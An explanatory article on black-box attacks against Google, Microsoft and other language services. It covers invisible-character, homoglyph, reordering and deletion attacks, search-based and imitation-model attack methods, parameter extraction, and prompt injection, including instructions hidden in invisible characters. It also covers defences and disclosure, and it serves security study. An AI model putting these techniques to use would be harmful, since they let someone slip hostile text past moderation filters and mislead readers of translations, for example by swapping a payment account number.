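# Black-Box Attacks on Commercial Translation and Search Services, and Who Must Fix Them

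## How online language services process text, and what an outsider can reach

An online language service takes in text and returns something computed from it, such as a translation, a page of search results, or a score for how abusive a comment is. Google Translate, which opened in 2006, is probably the most familiar. More than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month and translate about a trillion words, according to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. Microsoft's rival service, Azure Translator, also works inside many of the company's own products. Thousands of businesses use those products, according to Microsoft's *Azure Translator Text translation*.

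A provider is the company that runs such a service. A customer is a business that builds the service into its own product, such as a shop that shows foreign reviews in the buyer's language. Customers can filter text before passing it on and choose among the models on offer, but the provider controls the model and the software around it.

Since 2021, researchers, journalists and ordinary users have repeatedly made online language services fail using only a text box or a web page of their own. Their methods depend on how a service processes text between the user's input and the answer.

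### From stored characters to a translation

*Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced a new model for Translate in December 2025 and demonstrated it on the sentence "he announced it right before me and really stole my thunder". The service receives these eleven words as 59 numbers, because computers store text as a sequence of code points, each a number that a standard assigns to one character. Nearly all modern systems follow the Unicode standard, in which the letter h is 104, e is 101 and the space is 32.

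Boucher's *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), a technical report drawn from a Cambridge doctoral dissertation, describes a version of Unicode with 143,859 characters across 154 scripts. Unicode also defines control characters, many of which have no shape and only affect how software lays out the surrounding text. A separate encoding standard, usually UTF-8, determines how each character's code point is stored as bytes. UTF-8 uses one byte for h, two for ó, and up to four for other characters.

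A program displays text by decoding the bytes into code points, looking up the characters, applying the control characters and drawing the shapes from a font. Different sequences of code points can produce the same image. For example, the Latin letter a is code point 97 and the Cyrillic а is code point 1072, but they look the same in most fonts.

The service may clean the text before it reaches a model, partly by normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same visible text into one standard form. Unicode can encode the é in "café" as a single character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent, and normalisation turns one into the other. Unicode's normalisation rules do not merge the Latin and Cyrillic a, because the two letters belong to different alphabets. A provider that wants to merge them needs an extra rule that does not damage ordinary Russian text.

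Next, a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, the units that the model represents as numbers. Early systems kept a dictionary of whole words and replaced any other word with a single "unknown" placeholder. Most current systems work with pieces of words. Byte pair encoding and the similar WordPiece algorithm make tokens from character sequences that recur often, so a rare word like "thunderstruck" might be split into "thunder" and "struck". All five open-source models that Boucher tested, from Facebook, IBM and HuggingFace, use one of these two methods.

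The tokeniser matches text only by its code points. If one letter of "thunder" is replaced by a look-alike from another alphabet, the string no longer matches the token for "thunder", and the tokeniser uses small fragments or the unknown placeholder instead. Some software then copies the unknown word straight into the output. The user doesn't notice the change. Encoding attacks all exploit this difference between the text the user sees and the code points the tokeniser reads, whether they use invisible characters, look-alike letters, reversed display order or hidden backspaces.

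The model converts each token into a list of numbers and computes with those. In the Transformer, the usual design for translation, an encoder turns the source sentence into an intermediate representation and a decoder produces the target sentence from it. The service then joins the output tokens into text. In Google's example, the Spanish output was "lo anunció justo antes que yo y me robó todo el protagonismo", which correctly translates the idiom about stolen thunder as one about stolen limelight.

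An outsider sees very little of this processing. Microsoft (2026) gives developers a sample request that consists of the word "Ciao" and the codes for Italian and English. The response contains "Hello", a language code and a count of four source characters. The tokens and the model's internal numbers never leave the provider's machines.

### How a web page reaches a search result

Outsiders can feed text to a translator only through its input, but they can reach a search engine through both the queries they type and the web pages they write. Google's guide for site owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving.

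Crawling means finding and fetching pages. The web has no central register, so Google discovers new pages by following links from pages it already knows and by reading lists of addresses that site owners submit. Its crawler, Googlebot, also renders each page in a recent version of Chrome and runs the page's scripts, because the text on many sites appears only after the scripts run. Site owners can block the crawler.

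When Google indexes a page, it analyses the text, title and image descriptions. It groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page in each group to show in results, and may store the information in a database spread over thousands of computers. The great majority of pages in the index got there without anyone submitting them, but Google does not guarantee any page a place.

Serving starts when someone types a query. Google's software searches the index for matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and in Hong Kong.

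Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer queries in prose, add one more step. The ordinary ranking system fetches relevant pages from the ordinary index, and a language model writes a reply from their contents, with links. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can also generate further searches. Google's example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. To be eligible, a page must be in the index and fit to appear in results with a snippet, and its site must be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. These requirements are easy to meet, so anyone who can publish a page that Google indexes has a chance of putting text in front of the model when someone else asks a question.

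### What an outsider knows and can do

Security researchers classify attackers by what they control and what they know. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST slides on the same subject distinguish control over the training data, the model or the source code from query access, which is the ability to send inputs and see the outputs.

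A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model or its training data and, as SC Media explained in its summary of an earlier NIST guide, has the same access as any other member of the public. The cases from commercial services are black-box, and in them an outsider has three routes into the system.

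The most direct way for an outsider to reach a language service is to query it. Anyone can type into Google Translate, and anyone with an account can send thousands of requests to a paid interface. The attacker sees every answer and can use it to adjust the next attempt. But the harm stays small as long as only the attacker sees the failures.

An attacker can reach other people by publishing pages, but feedback is slower and less certain because they have to wait for the crawler and may never learn why a page failed to appear.

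The remaining route is to send text to someone who will paste it into the service, or whose software will submit it automatically, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's session. Boucher imagines a government that wants to incite violence against a minority, using a language that the moderators at a large social network do not speak. The moderators depend on machine translation, so posts that the translator garbles are harder for them to block. This kind of attacker cannot see the result, but can often test the text on the same public service beforehand, revising it until it reliably causes errors.

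### Finding inputs that fail

An adversarial example is an input that leads a model to a wrong output. It is usually a normal input with a small alteration. Here f is the service, x is the original text and p(x) is the altered text. An attack on integrity succeeds if f(p(x)) ≠ f(x) even though a person would consider the two texts the same. A targeted attack must produce a particular output t, so that f(p(x)) = t. An attack on availability is meant to make the service take longer to process p(x) than x, whether or not the output is correct. In each case, the distance between x and p(x) may not exceed a perturbation budget b, which limits the number of changes.

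An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input would increase the model's error fastest, and then change the input in that direction. This works well on images because every pixel can shift by an amount too small to notice. Text is made of discrete units, so changes are harder to hide. A swapped letter looks like a typing error and a paraphrase often alters the meaning, so text models long seemed harder to attack.

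When the model is hidden, an attacker can't compute its gradient and has two general ways to work without it. One is transfer, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples against a model they can inspect, then submits them to the hidden one to see which still work. Some usually do, presumably because models that learned the same task from similar data share some weaknesses. Transfer needs few queries to the target, perhaps one per example, which makes it hard for a provider to spot.

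The other way is to search using only the outputs. Boucher used differential evolution, which begins with a random population of candidate alterations, each a list of numbers encoding where and how to change the text. For each candidate, the program picks three others, a, b and c, and computes a + F × (b − c), where F is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. It then builds a new candidate by taking some numbers from this sum and the rest from the original candidate. The program sends both to the service and keeps the new one if it scores at least as well.

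An untargeted attack on translation scores each altered text by the number of single-character edits between its translation and the translation of the original, so higher scores mean worse translations. After a set number of rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring candidate, which may not be the best one possible but doesn't need to be for the attacker's purposes. A population of s candidates over m rounds takes roughly s × m queries for a single sentence. A paid interface will answer these quickly, but a public web page may not.

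### From single-purpose models to general ones

For most of their history, translation services used models that could only translate. Google Translate relied on statistics about words and short phrases from 2006 and switched to neural networks in 2016. A general language model such as Google's Gemini can also answer questions, summarise and carry out instructions. To get a translation from such a model, a provider typically gives it an instruction to translate together with the user's text, and the model processes both as one sequence of tokens. The model may therefore follow instructions in the user's text instead of translating them, which is called prompt injection.

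In February 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) announced that Google Translate would offer alternative phrasings with advice on when to use each. Users can now also tap an "ask" button to add context. Text can affect a translator's behaviour in more ways when the translator also takes follow-up questions.

The replacement is far from complete. Google began it for text in December 2025, in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 other languages. *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026) reported that the older model still handled text translation in most other countries in mid-September 2026. In Japan, a switch between "Advanced" (Gemini) and "Classic" had just appeared, only in the Android app. 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations* describes an earlier version of the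 switch, which was preset to "Advanced" but supported it only for select languages.

Speech translation has developed faster. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) presented a new speech translation model on 2 December 2026. Google is rolling it out worldwide in the Translate app, according to *Google speeds up Gemini voice and live translation* (Qazinform, 2026).

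Google's and Microsoft's paid translation services use older, single-purpose neural models by default. Google also offers a Gemini-based "Translation LLM", and Microsoft offers language models such as GPT-5.4. Since a release in June 2026, Microsoft's customers have been able to choose between the two kinds for each request, with both ready for large-scale use. When the option was still in preview, Microsoft advised developers to use single-purpose models for real-time work, because they respond much faster and their output is more deterministic, and language models for documents and for work that a person will review.

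Two people who type the same sentence into what looks like the same service may reach different models with different weaknesses. An attack measured on Google Translate in 2021 is therefore weak evidence about what a user in the United States would see today, and somewhat better evidence for a user of the classic model. A single-purpose model that fails on an input will generally fail again on the next try, but a language model may fail on only some tries, so testers have to report its failure rate.

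### How a flaw reaches the company that can fix it

People who find a flaw can publish it at once, keep it to themselves or tell the company. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed delay, called an embargo, so that the company can fix it first. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a scope that the company sets. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for a known security flaw, which lets everyone affected refer to the same one.

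These customs came out of an argument about ordinary software. In 2004 Eric Rescorla concluded from data for 1988 to 2003 that publishing flaws did not clearly deplete the supply of them any faster. Ashish Arora replied that publicity gives firms a stronger incentive to fix flaws, and a year later Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made firms patch significantly sooner. Boucher, who recounts the dispute, thinks the core of the technology industry has settled on disclosing flaws after a delay, rather than immediately, as some wanted, or never, as corporate lawyers wanted. Other industries took longer to accept this. In 2013 Volkswagen sued university researchers who had privately reported a flaw in its remote key system.

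When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can help. The best established is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University backed by the US government. Kiran Sridhar and colleagues analysed data on 434,000 emails that had passed through it since 1993, covering roughly 46,000 vulnerabilities. Flaws in components that many products build on took longer to coordinate, and CERT/CC was more likely to step in when an exploit was already public or when no capable vendor would lead the repair.

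## Invisible characters against Google and Microsoft translation

In 2021 two groups of researchers made Google's and Microsoft's services mistranslate text that looked ordinary on screen. Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, inserted zero-width characters into hateful tweets and sent them to twelve commercial services. Two months later, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, described a wider class of encoding attacks and tried them on translators, toxicity filters and other language software. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published that paper in 2022.

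Criminals were already using zero-width characters in 2018. That year the developers of the email filter SpamAssassin discussed some found in sextortion scams, and the security firm Avanan caught phishers hiding them in links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. Pajola and Conti knew of no work before theirs that had tested these characters on machine learning systems.

### Four kinds of encoding attack

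Unicode contains invisible characters, which have no shape and no width. The zero-width non-joiner, for instance, keeps apart two letters that a font would otherwise join. Boucher and colleagues put a thousand invisible characters in the title of their paper. Readers would not notice them, but a tokeniser still processes them. An invisible character between two words typically reaches the model as an unknown token between two normal ones. Inside a word, it also makes the tokeniser split the word into shorter pieces, some of which happen to be words themselves.

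The table traces one sentence through an English-French model from Fairseq, Facebook's open-source toolkit. Dots mark the invisible characters. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, is based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation, and a score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Changes | Stored text | French output, put back into English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
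| 0 | And I think about my father. | And I think about my father. | 100 |
| 1 | And I think a·bout my father. | And I think that it's the end of the road for my father. | 19.3 |
| 2 | And I think· about my fat·her. | I think that the worry about my body fat worries her. | 12.4 |
| 3 | An·d I thi·nk about my f·ather. | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. | 1.9 |
| 4 | An·d· I think a·bout ·my father. | A parent parent parent parent I think that a parent parent … | 1.9 |
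| 5 | And· I thi·nk· ·about my fathe·r. | "And" several dozen times, then fragments | 0.9 |

The single change split "about" into "a" and "bout", and the French output contains the word "bout". With two changes, "father" became "fat" and "her", and the model translated "fat". With three or more changes, the output is almost unrelated to the original sentence.

Homoglyphs replace a letter instead of adding a character. If the model's vocabulary includes a token with the look-alike letter, the model uses that token, which it probably learned from few examples. Otherwise it receives the unknown token. In 2021 Google Translate correctly rendered the English string "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal". When Boucher and colleagues replaced the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, the service returned "папа", which means "father", so it was not simply copying an unknown word into its output. The string no longer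 matched the company's name, and its Cyrillic letters may have steered the model towards a Russian word spelled with them.

Reorderings exploit the Unicode control characters that set text direction when Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left, is mixed with English. One of these, the right-to-left override, makes the characters after it display in reverse. Boucher and colleagues stored "Send money to account", then the override, then the digits 4321. The screen showed "Send money to account 1234". The translation system received the digits in their stored order, so its French translation gave the account number as 4321. A French reader who made the payment would have no reason to suspect anything.

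More elaborate reorderings nest several direction-control characters to swap neighbouring letters throughout a sentence. A string of n characters has 2ⁿ⁻¹ such stored versions that all look the same, or more than 33 million for the 26-character payment sentence.

Deletion attacks use the backspace, a control character that Unicode inherited from older standards. If the stored text contains a letter followed by a backspace, a program that applies the backspace shows neither, but the model still receives both. Boucher and colleagues hid extra letters this way in "You are a coward and a fool", and a detector's toxicity score for the sentence fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

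Deletions are hard to use against other people because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker generally has to send the stored characters straight to the service. Invisible characters and homoglyphs are much easier to pass on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both arrived intact in phone messages and looked identical on Android and iOS. The four kinds of attack apply to any text that software processes, and *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) used all four to alter program code submitted to GPT models.

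### Searching with nothing but the answers

An attacker who wants a bad translation has to choose where to insert the invisible characters. The sentence about the father has 28 characters, so there are 29 places to insert one. Boucher and colleagues used three kinds of invisible character, which gives 87 possible single changes, and a program could try them all. With five changes there are more than 40 million combinations, so they used differential evolution, the search method that starts with random candidates and combines them to find better ones.

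The search ran 32 candidates for at most ten rounds, or about 350 queries per sentence for each technique and budget. A candidate's score was the edit distance between its translation and that of the unaltered sentence.

The same program works for other attacks with small changes to the scoring. To force a particular output, it looks for translations as close as possible to the target. To slow a service down, it scores inputs by how long each answer takes.

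A search for the largest edit distance favors garbled output, which isn't always the most harmful kind. Changing an account number from 1234 to 4321 takes only four edits, so the search would select the string of repeated "And"s instead. An attacker who wanted the wrong account number would have to target that output specifically.

The main experiments used budgets of zero to five changes. One change means one invisible character, one homoglyph, one letter with its backspace, or one swap of neighbouring letters. A swap takes ten control characters, so five swaps add fifty characters to a sentence that looks no longer than before. The limit of five made the techniques comparable, but a real attacker has little reason to respect it, since a reader can't see additional changes.

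The search only compares outputs, so it can also work without the confidence scores that some services return. Boucher and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on a Facebook model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using 100 sentence pairs. With a budget of five, up to 80.0% of the attacks succeeded when the search could use the model's probabilities, and up to 79.6% when it could use only the final label. A provider would therefore gain very little by hiding the scores.

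The attack is also easy to repeat. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues run a website that generates altered strings and checks whether a given string has been altered. TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for testing language models, includes the four alterations and the search as a ready-made recipe.

### Five hundred sentences on an open model, twenty on each service

The most thorough test of translation used the Fairseq model, which the researchers could run on their own machines. They attacked 500 sentences from a standard test set with every technique and every budget. Each altered sentence took an average of 432 seconds to find, so the full set needed about 50 days of computing, which they spread over a cluster. BLEU scores fell further as the budget grew. Across all the models, Boucher and colleagues concluded that one change could significantly reduce the performance of a vulnerable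 model and that three could break most models.

The researchers also used the search to slow the model down. Altered sentences at least doubled the processing time. Reorderings slowed the model most, perhaps because each one adds so many characters. Many such requests at once might degrade a public service, but they didn't test this on any live system.

Querying commercial services costs money, so these tests were much smaller. Boucher and colleagues used 20 sentences on Google Translate and 20 on Microsoft's Azure, all shorter than 50 characters, and cut the search from ten rounds to three. If they kept the population at 32, they still sent roughly 50,000 requests to each service.

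Both services translated the altered sentences worse, and the translations got worse as the budget grew. The paper's appendix plots the BLEU scores as curves without giving exact values. The scale stops at 40, so even the unaltered sentences seem to have scored about 40 at most. BLEU penalises any wording that differs from the reference, even if it is correct, so a score of 40 is not unusual for a good translation.

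Sentences built to fool one service also degraded the other's translations, so an attacker could find them using only Microsoft's translator and then use them on Google's. The attack probably transferred easily because it depends less on what each model learned than on how the software handles stored characters, which both services are likely to do in similar ways.

Twenty sentences are enough to prove that the flaw existed in both services in 2021, but too few to estimate precisely how often an attack would succeed. If each sentence is counted as a pass or a failure, an attack that worked on 10 of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 27% to 73%. Even 20 successes would only establish, with 95% confidence, a rate above 86% for sentences of the same kind. The sample is also too small to rank Google against Microsoft or one technique against another. However, the short search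 probably understates what a patient attacker could do.

The group also tested toxicity filters. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's open-source classifier by up to 75% on 250 toxic sentences, while invisible characters had no effect. They tried 50 sentences on Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity filter, which again recognised fewer of them as the budget grew.

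### Zero-width characters against twelve services

Pajola and Conti tested far more sentences with a cruder method. They began with 1,430 tweets that a research dataset labels as hateful, and kept the 1,094 in which VaderSentiment, a free tool, found a negative word. Their program inserted either one zero-width space in the middle of each negative word or one between every two adjacent letters. It ran no search and didn't use the services' output to adjust the tweets. This was also a form of transfer, because VaderSentiment had chosen the words to attack.

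Their best-known example is "I wanna kill you". They added 15 invisible characters to its 16 visible ones, and Google Translate returned "ti voglio bene", Italian for "I love you". They hadn't aimed for that answer and couldn't have, because their method damages a translation without controlling the result.

For the four translators, they compared each service's Italian translation of an altered tweet with its translation of the original. A BLEU score of 1.0 therefore means the invisible characters made no difference. Unlike the scores of Boucher and colleagues, these scores separate the effect of the attack from the ordinary quality of the service.

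| Translator | Median, one character per negative word | Median, one between every pair of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| IBM | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft | 0.47 | 0.34 |

These medians come from more than a thousand tweets, so they are much better evidence of Google's and Microsoft's typical behaviour than the twenty-sentence tests. A single invisible character in each negative word changed most of their translations. However, the test covers only one language pair and one kind of text, and it counts harmless rewording as change.

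The attack's effect on the other eight services varied widely. Amazon's sentiment analyser was the only one of the twelve services it didn't affect. Microsoft's gave the original tweets a median negativity of 0.95 and the most heavily altered ones 0.05, so it rated hateful messages as almost neutral. Google's median fell from 0.5 to 0.2. The attack had little effect on the two toxicity filters, lowering Perspective's median from 0.95 to 0.83 and Microsoft's from 0.99 to 0.86. In all, Pajola and Conti counted eight services as strongly affected and three as mildly affected.

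Pajola and Conti's experiments on their own models suggest why. They trained several models to tell positive tweets from negative ones, then added invisible characters to about 75,000 negative tweets. A model that read whole words mistook 6% of the original tweets for positive and 37% of the altered ones. A model that read single characters and discarded any it didn't recognise mistook 5% of the originals and 4% of the altered ones, because discarding the invisible characters recovered the original text. They suspected that the toxicity filters also worked character by character, since the filters' makers would expect misspelled comments. Boucher and colleagues similarly guessed that some tokenisers ignore these characters, but they also thought the training data might have contained them.

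### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

Both groups reported their findings to the companies and proposed repairs.

The simplest fix is to delete invisible characters. Pajola and Conti found that this returned VaderSentiment's scores on the altered tweets to their original values. They also suggested that a provider could process both the raw and the cleaned text and treat different outputs as a sign of attack.

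Recent work supports deleting invisible characters from English text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors of AI-written text, cleaning exactly restored 97% of documents containing zero-width characters. The inserted characters had led one detector to flag 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written, and cleaning reduced this to 1%.

A translation service can't treat every invisible character as an attack, because Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner in ordinary spelling and many emoji consist of several characters held together by a joiner. For applications that must keep these characters, Boucher and colleagues recommend adding them to the model's vocabulary so that they no longer become unknown tokens.

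Deleting direction-control characters is also the wrong fix. If a filter removes the override from the payment sentence, the remaining text still has 4321 where the reader saw 1234. It is better to apply the control characters as a display would, and give the model the characters in the order they appear on screen. Backspaces should also be applied, because deleting them leaves the extra letters behind. Boucher and colleagues doubt that ordinary text has much need for backspaces, so a service could instead warn the user when it finds one.

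Homoglyphs are the hardest to clean. The standard normalisation, NFKC, turns decorative forms such as 𝔗 into a plain T, but it doesn't merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, although developers often assume that it does (*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, 2026). Merging them requires a table that maps each unusual character to its common counterpart. According to *Stringalign* (2026), the Unicode Consortium publishes two lists that could serve as a starting point. One contains characters that are often identical in well-coordinated typefaces, and the other contains a much broader set that people might confuse.

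A larger table catches more attacks and also damages more innocent text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compared Unicode's broad list with a shorter, hand-picked one:

| Table of look-alikes | Substituted characters it removed | Unaltered documents it rewrote |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode's broad list | 98.0% | 15% |
| Hand-picked list | 61.8% | 3% |

The broad list also made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing, and it didn't restore their ability to spot AI text. The hand-picked list caused no additional false alarms. This trade-off would probably be worse for a translation service, because it handles Russian and Greek, where the look-alike letters are correct. The service would have to apply the table only to words that mix alphabets, or take the language into account.

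Other choices matter as much as the size of the table. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), also designed to detect AI-written text, cleans text by replacing known homoglyphs, standardising punctuation, removing accents, stripping format characters and tidying spaces, in that order. Removing accents would be unacceptable in a translator, since French "pêche" (fishing or peach) and "péché" (sin) would become the same word. The study found that cleaning incoming text worked, but that cleaning the training data as well made the detector less robust, because it was no longer trained on altered text.

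Defenders who know which attacks to expect do much better. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested text cleaners against attacks designed to push a language model into wrong answers. In one setting, a group of Unicode tricks succeeded 34.9% of the time without cleaning, 23.7% with a narrow cleaner and 1.5% with a broad one. The broad cleaner had an advantage because its author wrote it with the list of attack types in mind.

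Boucher and colleagues also tested a defence that does not need a list of known tricks. The software applies any control characters, draws the text as an image, reads the image back with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the result to the model. The attacks depend on differences between what people see and what the computer stores, and reading the image removes most of those differences. On the altered sentences from the Fairseq experiment, the defence stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack, and most of the homoglyph attacks.

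The OCR defence lowered BLEU on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread ordinary letters. It misread homoglyphs more often, so the defence weakened as the number of homoglyphs grew. A better OCR program would reduce both problems, and a provider can add the step without retraining its translation model. But the step would require more computing and make translations slightly worse for everyone, including the great majority who never submit an altered text.

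OCR can also be attacked. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes how someone with access to an OCR model's training could plant a backdoor that makes it insert invisible characters when an image contains a certain pattern. The recognised text would look right to a human checker but still carry the attack. Boucher has also co-written a later paper on text attacks against OCR, so OCR may be a less general defence than it seemed in 2021.

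### How newer models handle the same characters

The 2021 results describe models that providers have been replacing, and tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that invisible characters are much less likely to disrupt general language models. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted several times as many invisible characters as there were visible ones, and many models still performed well. In the Fairseq example, five invisible characters had reduced a translation to repetitions of one word. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' ability to work with text that the tokeniser has split into odd fragments, and to mechanisms that remove noise during processing.

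Homoglyphs still cause some errors. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to alter course questions so that people could read them easily and chatbots could not. Most popular chatbots recognised many of the substitutes and restored the original letter, so the researchers asked the models about individual characters until they found some that the models didn't know, including a variant of the digit 7 that Gemini failed to identify. This smaller version of the 2021 search still works, but the attacker now has to look for characters that the model has not learned.

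Results for Chinese vary a lot between models. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested ten of them on moderation tasks after replacing Chinese characters with similar-looking forms, a trick closely related to homoglyphs. In the tests that took substitutes from other scripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 94% to 97% of the items it had classified correctly in their original form right, depending on the test variant. GPT-5.5 kept 76% to 85%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 60% to 78%. Even on unaltered text, the ten models were right only 55% to 72% of the time.

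Smaller classifiers remain easy to fool. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector of AI-written text built on the older RoBERTa model caught every unaltered sample. It missed 13% of samples when researchers replaced 5% of the letters, about 14 per text, and 41% when they replaced 20%. Replacing more made no further difference. Many filters still use models of this kind because they are cheap to run.

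None of these tests queried Google Translate or Azure Translator, so they are only indirect evidence about the two services. The Gemini version of Google Translate probably copes with stray invisible characters. The classic version and the default models in both companies' paid services are dedicated translation models, closer in design to those that failed in 2021, and depend more on whatever input cleaning the providers have added since. A model that can interpret invisible characters may also follow instructions hidden in them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) showed that GPT-5.2 and Claude models could sometimes decode and follow instructions written entirely in these characters.

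## Copying a commercial model through its public interface

Boucher and colleagues tried every candidate input on the translator they were attacking, so each new sentence required a new round of queries. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a copy of the translator on its ordinary answers and searching for failures on the copy. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied the translators of Google, Microsoft's Bing and Systran, a specialist translation company, and then used the copies to attack the originals.

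### Training a translator on another translator's answers

AI companies often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that they own, a technique called distillation. An attacker does the same with someone else's model, without knowing its design or training text.

To find out how much this ignorance matters, Wallace and colleagues first tested copying on their own models. Their original German-English model scored 34.6 BLEU on a set of TED talks. A copy with the same design, trained on the original's translations of the same sentences, scored 34.4. A copy with a different design, trained on translations of European Parliament debates, needed three times as much text but still scored 33.8.

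The copies also reproduced the original's quirks. A copy's translations scored about 70 BLEU against the original's, whereas two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored only 62.1 against each other. This similarity is useful to an attacker, who can search the copy for mistakes that the original also makes.

The researchers collected German translations of about 4.5 million English sentences from the commercial services and trained a copy of each service. On a standard test of news sentences, Google scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran scored 27.8 and its copy 27.6. The researchers also copied Google's Nepali-English translator. The original scored 22.1, the copy 22.0, and the best public system 15.1.

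Wallace and colleagues estimated the cost of the English-German data, excluding the computing needed for training. At list prices, Google would charge $12,803 and Microsoft $6,000. Collecting the same translations from a free web page would take about 6,200 hours on the cheapest rented machine and cost roughly $10. At the time, many public demonstration pages did not limit the number of requests.

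### Errors that worked on the originals

Wallace and colleagues used the copy's gradient to estimate which replacement for each token would bring the copy closest to a chosen error. They tried the 50 most promising replacements, kept the best, and repeated this until the copy made the error. They sent the sentence to the real service only after that.

They produced four kinds of error this way. A targeted flip changes one chosen word in the translation. When they changed 100°F to 102°F in "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!", Google's German version gave the temperature as over 22°C, which is mild. Malicious nonsense is gibberish that has an offensive translation. Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into German as "I will bomb the country".

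The other two are phrases that cause translation errors when added after almost any sentence. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's translations nearly unrelated to its earlier output, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between them. Adding seven random tokens lowered the score only to about 60. A different phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test sentences, so someone could write a message in English that readers of the German translation would not see.

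Wallace and colleagues tested the two kinds of altered sentence on 200 examples. For the flips, they tried to replace a word in the translation with its opposite.

| Service | Flips that fooled the copy | Of those, also fooled the service | Nonsense that fooled the copy | Of those, also fooled the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
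| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

The flips worked against Google on about 38 of the 200 sentences. Most attempts failed, but each failure used only one query. Attacks prepared on the copy transferred to Google about twice as often as attacks prepared on an ordinary model trained on public translations, which transferred 8.8% of the time.

These changes are visible, unlike the invisible characters of 2021. The flips altered about a tenth of the tokens. Providers have changed their models since these April 2020 results, but copying a model requires only accurate answers from it, so it doesn't depend on any particular flaw.

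### Making the answers worse on purpose

Wallace and colleagues reported their findings to the three companies, together with a defence. For each sentence, the provider's model generates 100 alternative translations and discards any that differ too much from its best one. From the rest, the provider returns the translation that would push a copy's training furthest in the wrong direction. The provider has no access to the copy, so it estimates this effect using ten saved versions of a model of its own.

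In one setting, the defence lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the provider's own from 34.6 to 33.8. The provider lost 0.8 points to gain a lead of about one point, and it also had to generate the 100 extra translations. In the most aggressive setting, the share of malicious nonsense that transferred fell from 38% to 27%. That share would probably never reach zero, because even two models trained on separate halves of the same data shared 11.5% of these failures.

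Wallace and colleagues tested this defence only on their own research models, and they do not report whether any of the companies adopted it. The defence also gives honest customers slightly worse translations, unless the provider can tell them apart from people copying the model. Better engineering would not remove this problem, because the translations that train a copy are the same ones that honest customers pay for.

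### Reading a model's width from its scores

A copy behaves like the original but has different parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted some of the actual parameters of OpenAI's models. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one member was at OpenAI.

The attack concerns the last step of a language model's computation. Before this step, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden width. It multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. A formula then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

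Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2. From its two internal numbers, x and y, it computes the scores x, y, x + y and 2x − y. An outsider who sends three prompts might get these answers:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Row C is twice row A plus row B. However many prompts the outsider sends, every new row will be some combination of A and B, so the model has a width of 2. If the width were 3, row C would almost certainly not be a combination of A and B. In general, the answers form a matrix Q = WH, where H holds the hidden numbers for each prompt. The rank of Q, the number of independent answers, cannot exceed the width h, and in practice it equals h after enough prompts.

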